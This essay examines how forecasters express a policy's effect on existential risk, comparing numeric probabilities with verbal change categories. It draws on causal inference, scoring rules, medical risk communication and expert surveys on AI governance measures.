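# Verbal Categories and Numeric Probabilities in Forecasting How Policies Affect Existential Risk

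## What a policy effect on existential risk is, and the forms an estimate can take

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. People who advise governments on advanced AI, engineered pathogens or nuclear weapons want to know how much a proposed policy would raise or lower such a risk. There is no record of past existential catastrophes, so estimates rely heavily on expert judgment. An expert can estimate the effect in numbers ("from 3% to 2%") or as a category on an ordered verbal scale ("a mild reduction").

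### The event, the date and the two worlds

Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, argues that defining existential catastrophe as extinction alone leaves out outcomes that worry analysts at least as much, such as a totalitarian regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world. Probability estimates vary considerably with the event chosen. Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, give results from a 2022 tournament in which the Forecasting Research Institute questioned domain experts and superforecasters (generalists with top records in earlier forecasting tournaments). The experts put human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the death of at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period at 20%. The superforecasters' figures were 1% and 9%. A forecaster who claims that a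 policy "reduces catastrophic risk" therefore needs to specify which of these probabilities would fall.

Now suppose a country is considering a licensing rule: no company may train an AI model above a set amount of computing power until a regulator has approved its safety plan. A forecaster thinks the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 is 4% without the rule and 3% with it. (The rule and all its figures are invented.) The policy effect is the probability of the catastrophe if the policy is adopted minus its probability if it is not, by the same date:

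$$P(\text{catastrophe by 2100 with the rule}) - P(\text{catastrophe by 2100 without it}) = 3\% - 4\% = -1\ \text{point}$$

The baseline is 4%. The absolute change is a fall of one percentage point, to 3%, and the relative change is a cut of 25%, because one point is a quarter of the baseline. Both probabilities are degrees of belief. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) takes the relevant probability to be roughly the credence that an ideally reasonable observer should have given the evidence now available.

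A policy's estimated effect can depend heavily on the shared end date. If the rule only delayed a catastrophe from 2095 to 2110, it would remove the whole risk by 2100 and none of the risk by 2150. Disagreements about AI can also depend on the end date. In a later project that Rodriguez and Harris cover, a group worried about AI put the risk by 2100 at 25% and a sceptical group put it at 0.1%. The same groups gave 40% and 30% for a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years.

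Forecasters also need to specify what "without the rule" means. Holland (1986) argues in *Statistics and Causal Inference* that the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause. A licensing rule might have a large effect compared with no regulation, but a very small one compared with a voluntary code that most developers already follow.

Holland defines the effect of a treatment on a unit $u$ as $Y_t(u) - Y_c(u)$, the unit's response under the treatment minus its response under the control. Nobody can observe both responses, which he calls the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. If a ten-year-old spends the year on a new arithmetic course, we can't observe the score the same child would have got on the standard one. Statisticians address this by giving the new course to some children and not others, then comparing average scores. A laboratory scientist may instead assume that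 a piece of equipment would behave today as it did yesterday. Neither method helps much with the licensing rule, because there is only one world to treat, and after several more years of AI development it is hardly the same unit as before.

The forecaster is in a worse position than the arithmetic teacher, who sees one of the two scores. Whether or not the policy is adopted, people will see only whether the catastrophe happened, not how probable it was. If it hasn't happened by 2100, the probability could have been 3%, 4% or 30%.

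### Five ways to answer

The same belief about the licensing rule can reach a reader in quite different forms.

| Form | The forecaster's answer | What a reader can work out |
|---|---|---|
| Point probabilities | 4% without the rule, 3% with it | Baseline, absolute change and relative change |
| Ranges | 2–6% without the rule, 1–5% with it | Rough level of risk; an effect anywhere from −5 to +3 points |
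| Ratio | The rule multiplies the risk by 0.75 | Relative change only |
| Probability words | "Remote" without the rule, "remote" with it | Rough level of risk |
| Change category | "Mild reduction" | Direction and rough rank |

A forecaster may be quite sure that the rule helps and unsure only how high the risk is without it. Giving two separate ranges, as the row for ranges does, hides this. Subtracting one range from the other gives anything from a large benefit to a sizeable harm, so the reader can't tell whether the forecaster expects the rule to help. A range for the effect itself, such as a fall of 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points, would make that clear.

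A reader given only a ratio learns that the rule cuts the risk by a quarter, but not whether the risk falls from 4% to 3% or from 0.4% to 0.3%. Describing the risk with and without the rule in probability words can hide the effect. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, by Friedman, Baker and colleagues, reproduces US intelligence guidelines in which "remote" covers 1% to 5%, so risks of 4% without the rule and 3% with it would both be "remote".

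A change category avoids that problem because it describes the effect directly. The scale here has five steps: substantial reduction, mild reduction, little or no change, mild increase, and substantial increase. The reader learns the direction of the effect and roughly where it ranks in size, but not the baseline risk or whether "mild" refers to percentage points or to a share of that baseline.

*Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* lists nine ways of expressing uncertainty, from most to least precise. A full probability distribution comes first, and predefined categories rank below rounded figures and ranges but above loose verbal qualifiers. The article also distinguishes uncertainty about a thing from the quality of the evidence about it, a distinction that is easy to lose when the answer is a category. The International Agency for Research on Cancer puts processed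 meat and cigarettes in the same class, "carcinogenic to humans", because it finds the evidence of a link equally strong for both. Many people took this to mean that they are equally dangerous. Readers of a forecast of "substantial reduction" may similarly confuse a large effect with strong evidence of some effect, unless the forecaster reports the two separately.

### What arithmetic each form allows

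*On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) sorts scales by what their numerals represent. On a nominal scale, numerals are only names, like the numbers on football shirts. On an ordinal scale, they show order but not distance, as when harder minerals get higher numbers. An interval scale, such as Centigrade, has equal steps but an arbitrary zero, so a rise of ten degrees is the same anywhere on the scale, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. A ratio scale, such as length, has equal steps and a true zero, so one length can be twice another.

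Each type of scale allows the same calculations as the types before it, plus some new ones. Ordinal data support comparisons, medians and percentiles. Means and differences require an interval scale, and proportions require a ratio scale.

A policy's effect is a difference between two probabilities, so calculating it takes more than a ranking. Nobody can subtract "very unlikely" from "unlikely" if the terms are only ranked. Calculating a relative change also requires a true zero, which probabilities have, so 3% is three quarters of 4%. An expert who picks a category of change has in effect done the subtraction privately and reports only the category the result falls in. The middle category means roughly no change, so readers can still tell whether the expert expects the policy to raise or lower the risk, which a purely ordinal scale doesn't guarantee.

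When verbal categories are averaged, the ranking of policies can depend on the numbers assigned to the categories. Suppose three experts rate two rules. All three give rule A a "mild reduction". For rule B, one expert answers "substantial reduction" and the other two answer "little or no change". If the three categories are coded as −2 for "substantial", −1 for "mild" and 0 for "little or no change", rule A has the larger mean reduction (−1 against −0.67). But if the experts mean a cut of 5 percentage points by "substantial" and half a point by "mild", rule B has the larger mean reduction (about −1.67 points against −0.5). Both codings preserve the order of the categories, and the ratings give no reason to prefer either. The median does not depend on the coding (rule A gets "mild reduction", rule B "little or no change"), but it does not reflect how large the one big effect might be.

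Stevens thought means on ordinal scales improper, but he conceded that they often lead to fruitful results and that a ban would probably serve no good purpose. The error depends on how unequal the steps are. Later statisticians have disputed whether scale types should dictate the choice of statistics. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, complain that people who use the typology this way ignore both the old criticisms and decades of progress in data analysis. Even if they are right, the choice between rules A and B in the example changes with the size of the steps, so anyone who averages the ratings needs to give the reader a numerical assumption about that size.

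### How anyone can tell whether a forecast was good

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply. For example, around 70% of the events given a 70% chance should occur. Calibration alone is a weak test. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) gives an example of ten weather forecasts, with rain on three of the occasions. Someone who said "30%" every time would be perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts wouldn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

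The Brier score also rewards telling the occasions apart. It is the mean squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes, where an event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not, and lower is better. The constant forecaster pays $(1-0.3)^2 = 0.49$ on each rainy occasion and $0.3^2 = 0.09$ on each dry one:

$$\frac{3 \times 0.49 + 7 \times 0.09}{10} = 0.21$$

The actual forecasts, which varied with the weather, scored about 0.10. (Brier added up the errors for rain and for no rain, so his own figures are double these: 0.42 and 0.19.)

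The score also removes the incentive to exaggerate. A forecaster who believes that rain has a 70% chance and says so can expect a score of 0.21, but would expect a worse score, 0.30, if they claimed that rain was certain.

All of this requires resolved questions, and existential risk has none. Even if it had some, small probabilities would be hard to check. If the true rate of a type of event were 3%, each observation would shift the odds between "3%" and "4%" by a factor of only about 1.0014 on average, so it would take roughly 2,100 independent cases to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right figure. A policy effect is even harder to check, because scoring it directly would require outcomes both with and without the policy. Evidence on whether numbers or categories make forecasts more accurate therefore has to come from events such as elections and wars, and applying it to policy effects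 on existential risk is an extrapolation.

Friedman and colleagues point out that when an analyst expresses "high confidence", readers cannot reliably tell whether the analyst means a probability nearer 70% or nearer 90%. A researcher has to translate the phrase into a number before scoring it.

### What the estimate is for

No one form of estimate is best for all its uses, which include eliciting an expert's judgment, supporting further reasoning, and informing a policymaker.

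There is a case for using words at the first stage. *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers*, Dhami and Mandel's review of the experimental literature, reports that people find words easier and more natural than numbers. An expert with no basis for choosing between 3% and 4% may still have good reasons to think that the licensing rule would help. Ezra Karger, research director at the Forecasting Research Institute, concedes in the interview published by Rodriguez and Harris that researchers do not know how to elicit forecasts of low-probability events. He still wants the numbers stated openly, because policy debates already rest on unstated forecasts, and people can find where they disagree more easily when they start from figures.

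Numbers have a clearer advantage when forecasters reason about a policy's effect. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) splits the probability of an existential outcome into two branches, one that runs through a specified AI catastrophe and one that does not, such as a gradual loss of human control over institutions. Suppose that without the licensing rule the catastrophe has a probability of 6%, half of such catastrophes would be existential, and the other branch contributes 1%, for a total of 3% + 1% = 4%. If the rule cuts the catastrophe's probability to 4% and changes nothing else, the total falls to 3%. But if the rule also concentrates power in a few licensed companies, and this raises the other branch from 1% to 2%, the total returns to 4%. A forecaster who had only the words "a substantial reduction on one branch and a mild increase on the other" could not tell whether the rule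 helps.

Communicating the estimate is a separate problem. Dhami and Mandel describe a paradox in which most people prefer to send uncertainty in words but receive it in numbers. The Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961 is the standard warning. As Friedman and colleagues retell it, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed among themselves that the plan had about a 30% chance of success, then wrote to President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance", which he took as good odds. But Karger thinks that policymakers find it hard to rely on a "black box number" from strangers and easier to rely on analysts who explain the mechanisms behind a judgment. Some institutions divide the work for this or similar reasons. EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, written for the European Union's food safety agency, sets separate tasks for the scientists who assess uncertainty and the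 staff who communicate it.

So an expert might answer in one form, an analyst might calculate in another, and a minister might read a third. Each conversion can lose information, and whether the loss matters depends on the decision. When informed people differ 250-fold about the baseline, as the two groups on AI risk did, the gap between 3% and 4% can look like false precision, and using a category that omits it may be more honest. But on Bostrom's assumptions, which value future lives equally with present ones and add them up, cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. Anyone who accepts that calculation could consider a policy's benefit decisive even if a forecaster classed it as "little or no change". The question is whether replacing numbers with a category removes only false precision or also information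 that the policymaker needs for the decision.

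## What "substantial reduction" and "mild increase" leave unsaid

A forecaster who answers "substantial reduction" instead of "from 3% to 1.5%" is less precise and also omits the baseline risk and whether the change is in percentage points or a share of that baseline. The answer may also leave out the end date, the alternative policy and the assumed level of enforcement. Two forecasters can therefore pick the same category when they disagree about a policy's effect, or different categories when they agree.

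### Percentage points or a share of the baseline

Suppose two forecasters both think that a policy would halve the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100. One is an AI expert who starts from 3%, and the other is a superforecaster who starts from 0.38%. (These were the median estimates of the two groups in the 2022 tournament, according to *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*.) Their absolute effects are:

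$$3\% - 1.5\% = 1.5\ \text{points} \qquad\qquad 0.38\% - 0.19\% = 0.19\ \text{points}$$

Both may say "substantial reduction" because each expects the risk to halve, but the absolute reductions differ by a factor of about eight. The gap can be wider within a single group. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%, so halving the risk would remove between 0.125 and 6 percentage points.

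Suppose instead that the two forecasters agree on the absolute change, a reduction of 0.19 percentage points. For the superforecaster, that is still half of the risk, so it remains "substantial". For the expert, it lowers the risk from 3% to 2.81%, a cut of about 6%, which sounds like "mild reduction" or even "little or no change". Someone comparing the two answers would conclude that the forecasters disagree about the policy, when they disagree only about the baseline.

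Defining the categories in percentage points would remove the ambiguity but make the scale awkward to use. If "substantial reduction" means a fall of at least one percentage point, the superforecaster can never choose it, because they estimate the whole risk at 0.38%. Even a policy that eliminated the risk would count as a mild reduction. Increases have no comparable limit, since a risk of 0.38% could rise by almost 100 points.

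"Mild increase" is just as ambiguous, because a forecaster could defend calling the same change "mild" or "substantial". *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2025) uses a rise from 3% to 4.5% to show how many forms one difference can take. The rise is a relative increase of 50% and an absolute increase of 1.5 percentage points. The chance of avoiding the bad outcome also falls from 97% to 95.5%, or by about 1.5% in relative terms.

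### Date, alternative and enforcement

Even a plain probability needs context. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for writers of patient decision aids, criticizes the sentence "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%" for omitting whose chance it is. The guide prefers "Every year 10% of those with pre-diabetes develop diabetes", which gives both a group and a period.

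"Mild reduction in existential risk" also doesn't specify an end date or an alternative to the policy. Two forecasters who make different assumptions about either may choose different categories without disagreeing about anything.

Enforcement is easier to overlook. Take the licensing rule that lowers the risk from 4% to 3%, and suppose this assumes a regulator with the staff and powers to apply it. A forecaster who sees only a 40% chance of proper enforcement, and thinks an unenforced rule would do nothing, expects a fall of 0.4 points. Another gives the same 40% but thinks an unenforced rule would push developers into secrecy and raise the risk by half a point. That forecaster expects almost no change:

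$$0.4 \times (-1) + 0.6 \times (+0.5) = -0.1\ \text{points}$$

Both agree with the original forecaster about what an enforced rule would do. A minister deciding whether to pass the law needs the estimate that allows for poor enforcement. An official deciding how much money to give the regulator needs both estimates, because the difference between them is the effect of funding proper enforcement.

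The question writer can settle these points in a sentence, but the baseline is harder to settle. In the European Commission's consumer survey, respondents are asked how prices have developed "over the last 12 months", so "risen slightly" at least refers to a known period. In a companion question, they compare the next 12 months with the past 12, choosing from answers such as "increase at the same rate", but the question doesn't state the past rate. *The Role of Inflation Perceptions in Consumer Inflation Expectations* (Bussière, Gilbert and Grishchenko, 2026) reports that "at the same rate" was the most common answer in both Finland and Greece. When respondents were asked for figures, median expected inflation was 2% in Finland and 10% in Greece.

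### Relative and absolute figures in medicine

Doctors have the same choice when they describe a treatment's benefit. If 10% of untreated people and 5% of people on a drug break a hip within three years, a doctor can say that the drug "cuts the risk by 50%" or that it "prevents fractures in 5% of patients".

Cochrane's *Using different statistical formats for presenting health information* (Akl and colleagues, 2011) reviews 35 studies of such choices. When people saw the same benefit in relative terms, they perceived it as larger by 0.41 standard deviations (95% interval 0.03 to 0.79) and found it more persuasive by 0.66 (0.51 to 0.81). The estimate for perceived size is the less precise of the two. Health professionals reacted in much the same way as the public. A newer review of 101 studies, by Benda and colleagues, reports strong evidence that relative differences make a treatment seem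 more effective, although that rating rests on only two findings about numerical formats.

*The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks* (Farmer, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 57% of patients chose a medicine when they read its benefit in relative terms, compared with 15% when they read it in absolute terms. In another study, 94% of doctors who saw the relative reduction in deaths judged a drug effective, compared with 68% of those who saw the absolute reduction of two percentage points.

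The reviews disagree about whether people understand absolute risk reductions better than relative ones. Cochrane found almost no difference, whereas *Evidence-based risk communication*, a review of 91 studies, found that people were more accurate with absolute reductions. Either way, a relative reduction alone omits the baseline risk. *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication* gives the example of mammography, which "reduces the risk of dying from breast cancer by 25%" or, in absolute terms, saves one woman in a thousand. Together, those figures imply a baseline of about four in a thousand, close to the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction from AI. The CONSORT guidelines for reporting clinical trials recommend giving both kinds of figure, as *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* notes.

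Readers who get only the relative figure have to guess the baseline. Farmer and colleagues measured how well they do this, using a news story about mushrooms and mild cognitive impairment that the BBC ran in two versions in 2019. One version said that eating mushrooms lowered the risk by 50%, and the other said that it lowered the risk from 19 in 100 to 9 in 100. When 189 readers of the "50%" version estimated the two absolute risks, their median guesses were 17 and 9 in 100, close to the true figures. But the typical reader was off by 11 percentage points on the higher risk and 6 on the lower, while the typical reader of the other version remembered the right numbers.

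It is unclear how much of this applies to change categories, because the participants read figures about treatments, while forecasters choose words for policies. Cochrane found no studies of policymakers and none that measured what people actually did. Of the 205 findings in Benda and colleagues' review, only two compared numbers with words, and neither measured how large a difference seemed. A forecaster who thinks "this halves the risk" is plausibly more likely to choose "substantial" than one who thinks "this removes 0.19 points", but this is an inference from studies of how people read treatment figures.

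The result about guessing baselines probably understates the problem for existential risk. BBC readers have met people with memory problems and have some idea of how common those problems are. Nobody has comparable experience of human extinction, so we have little reason to expect readers' guesses of its probability to centre on the right figure.

### What people mean by "a little" and "a lot"

The best evidence on words for change comes from pain research. Patients rate their pain on a 100-point scale before and after treatment, then describe the change in words, so researchers can match the words to the numbers. *Pain relief that matters to patients* (Olsen, Bjerre and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 37 such studies with 8,479 patients. Across the studies, the smallest improvement that counted as important ranged from 8 to 40 points, or from 13% to 85% of the starting pain.

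Part of that spread comes from the studies' different wordings. The 85%, for instance, is from a study that counted only patients who felt "much improved" or better. But even where patients said "a little" or "a bit", the average fall in pain ranged across studies from 8 to 25 points, and from 13% to 34% of the starting pain.

Olsen and colleagues also had individual records for 918 patients. Those who began with more pain needed a larger absolute fall before they reported relief, but the relative fall they needed didn't clearly depend on where they began. This suggests that the words people use for a change depend on its size relative to the starting level. If forecasters do the same, "substantial reduction" will usually mean a reduction by a large share of the baseline. The pain studies are weak evidence about forecasters, though, because patients feel their pain both before and after the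 change, and most of the studies had average starting scores above 50 out of 100, far above a baseline of 0.38%.

Individuals also vary a great deal around the averages. *Psychometric validation and meaningful change thresholds* studied itching in patients with kidney disease. Patients who called themselves "minimally improved" had improved by 1.85 points on average, and those who said "much improved" by 3.54. The standard deviations were 1.73 and 2.08, so a "minimally improved" patient one standard deviation above the average had improved slightly more than the average "much improved" patient. *Relationship between pain relief, reduction in pain-associated sleep interference, and overall impression* found a similar overlap in patients with nerve pain after shingles. Of those whose pain fell by at least 30%, 70% called themselves "much" or "very much" improved, but so did 18% of those whose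 pain fell by less.

What people mean by a verbal label also depends on the topic. In *The role of response domain and scale label in the quantitative interpretation*, people used sliders to show how much they meant by answers such as "a little bit" and "quite a bit", and gave lower values for loneliness than for happiness. Similarly, a forecaster might mean different amounts by "mild" for a pandemic and for AI.

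Questionnaire designers can choose words that people space fairly evenly. Mutebi, Slack and colleagues (2016), in *Interpretation of verbal descriptors for response options*, found that people's ratings averaged 2.35 for "a little bit" and 7.65 for "quite a bit", close to the quarter and three-quarter marks of a ten-point scale. Translation can make the spacing uneven. *Investigating the response scale of the EORTC QLQ-C30 in German cancer patients* examines a questionnaire that translates "quite a bit" as *mäßig*. Participants rated the German word at 42 out of 100, but even spacing would have put it at 67. An international panel of experts could have this problem without noticing it.

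But people may choose different words because they believe different things, not because they use the words differently. Bussière and colleagues report that "risen slightly" was the most common description of recent prices in Germany, Austria and Finland, while "risen a lot" was the most common in France, Belgium and Greece. Actual inflation over the period differed by less than a percentage point between countries, but respondents' average estimates ranged from 2.9% in Finland to 11.6% in Greece. Greek respondents seem to have thought that prices had risen much faster, so their choice of words doesn't show that they have a lower threshold for "a lot". Without the numeric estimates, nobody could have separated a difference in vocabulary from a difference in belief. None of these studies asked about changes in small probabilities, where the two would be at least as hard to tell apart.

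### Direction, size and confidence

A judgment about a policy has at least three parts: whether the policy raises or lowers the risk, by how much, and how sure the forecaster is. "Mild reduction" covers only the first two. Forecasters who want to express doubt tend to add an adverb, but "probably a mild reduction" can describe quite different beliefs.

Suppose "probably" means 70%, a mild change in risk is half a percentage point, and a substantial change is two. A forecaster who says a policy will "probably" cause a mild reduction gives that outcome a 70% chance but doesn't say what could happen in the other 30%.

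| The other 30% | Average effect |
|---|---|
| No effect | −0.35 points |
| Substantial reduction | −0.95 points |
| Substantial increase | +0.25 points |

In the last row, the policy raises the risk on average, although a mild reduction is the most likely result. With a baseline of 4%, the forecaster might think there is a 70% chance that developers comply, which would lower the risk to 3.5%, and a 30% chance that they move to a country with no safety rules, which would raise it to 6%. The probability of catastrophe with the policy is then 4.25%. The policy effect is a difference between two degrees of belief, so it must include both possibilities, and the correct category for this forecaster is an increase.

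"Probably" may also refer only to the size, meaning that the forecaster is certain of a reduction and fairly sure it is mild. Or it may refer to the strength of the evidence. Readers can't tell which unless a convention defines the word, as the GRADE system for rating medical evidence does for treatment effects.

Answers on an agreement scale can mix the size of a change with confidence that it will happen. *Cognitive interviews guide design of a new CAM patient expectations questionnaire* describes tests of a questionnaire about complementary and alternative medicine. The interviewers asked people how they would respond to "My energy will improve" if they expected a small improvement. One chose "agree slightly", another "agree moderately", and another "neither agree nor disagree". Some apparently used the strength of their agreement to show the size of the change. Someone certain of a small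 improvement has no obvious answer on such a scale. A policy survey that asks experts how far they agree that "this policy would reduce existential risk" would have the same defect.

Forecasting questions would avoid most of this if they asked separately for the chance that the policy lowers the risk, the chance that it raises it, and the likely size of the change in each case. There is little research on how readers interpret the answers. Benda and colleagues found no studies that tested ways of showing uncertainty about a difference between probabilities.

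### No effect, no idea, and effects that cancel

The middle category, "little or no change", is the most ambiguous. One expert may choose it with good reason to think the policy is irrelevant to the risk. Another may have no idea what the policy would do and find that no other category fits better. A third may think the policy is equally likely to lower the risk by two points or raise it by two. All three could report an average effect of zero.

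The European consumer survey counts "stayed about the same" as zero inflation and treats "don't know" as a separate answer that produces no figure. Coding "don't know" as zero would count people who don't know as reporting stable prices. A five-step scale of policy effects without a "don't know" option can lead to a similar error, because an expert without an opinion has to skip the question or pick a category, and the middle one looks safest.

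The beliefs also call for different responses. More research on the policy's effect is a waste of money if the policy is irrelevant, but could be very valuable if the policy might move the risk by two points either way. Suppose a study could reveal the direction before the government had to decide. The government would adopt the policy only if it helped, which happens half the time, so it would expect to lower the risk by one point instead of zero. An expert with no idea should defer to anyone who has studied the question, but a survey that records the expert's answer as "no change" gives it the same weight as everyone else's.

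Effects can also cancel when the direction of each is known, as when the licensing rule makes accidents less likely but concentrates power in a few companies. More research on the total effect wouldn't help, but redesigning the rule might, for example by making licences easier for small companies to get. If a forecaster reports only the overall category, the people drafting the rule can't tell from it that a redesign might help.

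### What agreement on a category is worth

Despite all this, there is a good case for asking about rough relative size and leaving the baseline out. Suppose the expert and the superforecaster each split their estimate into the chance that someone builds an AI system capable of causing extinction by 2100, and the chance that such a system does so. (The split is invented, but the totals match the tournament medians.)

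$$30\% \times 10\% = 3\% \qquad\qquad 3.8\% \times 10\% = 0.38\%$$

They disagree about how likely anyone is to build such a system but agree about how dangerous it would be. If a safety requirement cuts that danger from 10% to 5%, both of their estimates of total risk halve. If a second policy would cut it only to 9%, both would prefer the first, provided that the two cost the same and have no other important effects. They can agree on this without settling their dispute over the baseline, and a debate that began with that dispute might never reach the point on which they agree.

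The argument holds only if the policy acts on a part of the problem that both forecasters see in the same way. If one point of the expert's 3% came from a route that the requirement doesn't affect, halving the rest would bring the total down to 2%, a cut of a third rather than a half. The baseline also matters if the policy has downsides, because downsides worth accepting to remove 1.5 percentage points of risk may not be worth accepting to remove 0.19.

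It also supports stating the effect as a share of the baseline, which can be done with a number. The two forecasters could agree on "about half" as easily as on "substantial reduction", and the reader wouldn't have to guess whether they meant the same thing. Words are more useful when an expert is confident that a policy would remove a large share of the risk but can't say whether that share is nearer a third or two thirds. Even then, the question has to ask for a share of the expert's own baseline. Otherwise, two experts who both answer "substantial" may agree only on the direction of the effect.

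## Where policies and AI risks are already rated in words

Several surveys have asked experts to judge AI policies in words, but most measured whether experts approved of a policy or agreed that it works. One used a scale from "greatly increase" to "greatly decrease", but it asked about stability and security, not existential risk. Most of these surveys date from 2022 to 2024, when AI systems were much weaker, so their results are outdated. Their scales still illustrate what a verbal answer does and doesn't measure.

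### Approval of a policy

In late 2022, the think tank Rethink Priorities sent its *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* to 229 people it considered knowledgeable about AI governance from a longtermist point of view, which gives great weight to the far future. It received 107 responses. Among other things, it asked respondents how they would feel about funding going to each of 53 "intermediate goals", which are narrower than "reduce existential AI accident risk" but broader than a single intervention. The think tank's example from global health is developing better or cheaper malaria vaccines.

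The answers measure approval of spending. Someone might welcome funding for a goal because it would greatly reduce risk, because few people are working on it, or because it's cheap and unlikely to backfire. Respondents also estimated the risk of existential catastrophe from AI, but that baseline doesn't show how much they expect funding to change the risk. A respondent who puts the risk at 30% and is keen to fund a goal might expect the funding to lower that risk by five percentage points, or by a hundredth of a point at very little cost.

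Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, in *New Survey* (2023), asked 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society to rate 50 statements about which practices companies should follow when trying to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds humans at a wide range of cognitive tasks). Answers ran from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", with a separate "I don't know". A majority agreed with 49 of the 50 statements, and only 4.5% of all ratings expressed disagreement. Because the experts agreed with almost everything, the results do little to help a policymaker choose between practices.

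Approval also depends on how burdensome a practice is, so experts may support an easy one that they expect to have little effect. In Schuett and colleagues' survey, nobody disagreed that companies should check customers' identities before letting them use powerful models. The following year, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked a different group whether such checks would reduce risk, and the checks scored relatively low. The two surveys worded the measure differently, so their results are only roughly comparable.

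### Agreement that a measure works

Uuk and colleagues surveyed 76 experts, a quarter of those they approached, about 27 measures that AI developers could take. The experts considered four "systemic risks" from the EU's AI Act: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, harmful bias and discrimination, and a category covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. None of these is existential risk as such, although an engineered pandemic could fall under the last category and also be an existential risk.

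The experts rated how far they agreed that each measure "would effectively reduce" each risk. They could answer "strongly disagree", "somewhat disagree", "neutral", "somewhat agree", "strongly agree", "I don't know" or "not feasible". They had to assume that the law required the measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator supervised them. Uuk and colleagues accept that the answers may therefore overstate what the measures would achieve in practice.

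Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information received the most support, with 70% to 91% agreement depending on the risk. Risk assessments before a model's release received 70% to 86%, and audits by outside parties received 62% to 87%.

These percentages show how many experts think a measure works, not how much they think it would do. Suppose the baseline risk is 4%, and nine out of ten experts think measure A would lower it by a hundredth of a percentage point. The tenth expects no effect. Five of the ten think measure B would lower the risk by two points, and the other five expect no effect. (All the figures are invented.)

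| | Experts who agree that it reduces the risk | Average expected reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Measure A | 90% | 0.009 points |
| Measure B | 50% | 1 point |

A policymaker who ranked the measures by agreement would choose A, although the average expected reduction from B is more than a hundred times larger. Answers of "strongly agree" wouldn't show which measure reduces risk more either, because an expert can be completely certain that a measure has a tiny effect.

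The word "effectively" may add some information about the size of the effect. One expert may take it to mean that the measure would lower the risk at all, and another that it would lower the risk by a worthwhile amount. Some experts may also agree more strongly when they expect a larger effect, as some patients did in the questionnaire tests on complementary medicine. The percentages probably reflect size to some extent, but nobody can work out the size from them without knowing how each expert read the question.

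Before the main survey, Uuk and colleagues asked 15 people at a conference to rate the effectiveness of 37 measures. No measure was rated "extremely effective" by a majority. The five highest-rated measures included "intolerable risk thresholds", which are limits set by a third party that would require a company to halt development, but did not include incident reporting. In the main survey, the thresholds received only 51% to 78% agreement, well behind incident reporting. This difference in ranking may mean little, because the earlier survey had only 15 respondents and used a different list of measures. But both surveys are consistent with the view that many measures would help and few would help a great deal.

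The main survey also asked each expert to pick the ten measures that would be most effective in combination, and almost two thirds included audits by outside parties. A limit of ten makes experts compare measures, which an agreement scale doesn't, so these picks are better evidence of which effects they think are largest. But the picks don't show how large experts think those effects are, because an expert who thinks audits would halve the risk counts the same as one who ranks them tenth and expects them to do very little.

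Uuk and colleagues warn against treating the percentage of experts who agree that a measure works as the percentage who endorse it, because the survey did not fully consider costs. An expert could strongly agree that a ban on some AI capability would reduce risk and still oppose the ban.

### A scale of increases and decreases

The survey closest to using change categories was part of a project to map possible AI futures. *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) collected judgments on 47 possible conditions, including a sudden jump in AI capabilities, an arms race between countries, and strong international governance. Respondents ranged from AI safety researchers to enthusiasts with basic knowledge. The survey received 79 responses on the conditions' likelihood and 42 on their impact.

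An apparent early version of the impact questionnaire asked how much each condition would increase or decrease "stability, safety, or security". The five answers were "greatly increase", "somewhat increase", "neither increase/decrease", "somewhat decrease" and "greatly decrease". The instructions called the middle answer "no effect".

An increase on this scale is good, unlike an increase on a scale of risk. The instructions also let respondents choose "no effect" if they couldn't tell which way a condition would push, so the middle answer could mean either that they didn't know or that they expected no change. Where every condition in a group was bad, respondents were supposed to rank them from least to most bad. An answer of "greatly increase" could therefore mean that a condition would make the world much more stable, or only that it was the least harmful of three bad options.

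Kilian and colleagues report the average answers as scores between 0 and 1. A fast jump in capabilities had the highest impact score, 0.88, followed by an arms race at 0.86. The scale probably ran from most beneficial at 0 to most harmful at 1, which fits the scores of 0.73 for weak international governance and 0.15 for strong governance. If so, respondents thought international cooperation, at 0.13, was beneficial, although the paper lists it among the conditions with the lowest impact.

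If the five answers were equally spaced from 0 to 1, those two governance scores are a little over two steps apart. Respondents apparently expected strong governance to make a considerable difference to stability. But the scores don't show how many percentage points of existential risk two steps represent, and averaging the answers already assumes equal spacing.

The likelihood scores can mislead in a different way, because Kilian and colleagues describe some of them as percentages when they are average ratings rather than probabilities. Advanced AI arriving within 20 years received 42 percent, arrival in 20 to 40 years 66 percent, and arrival after more than 40 years 43 percent. The periods barely overlap and advanced AI can first arrive in only one of them, but the figures add up to 151 percent because respondents rated each period separately, on a scale adapted from a risk management toolkit.

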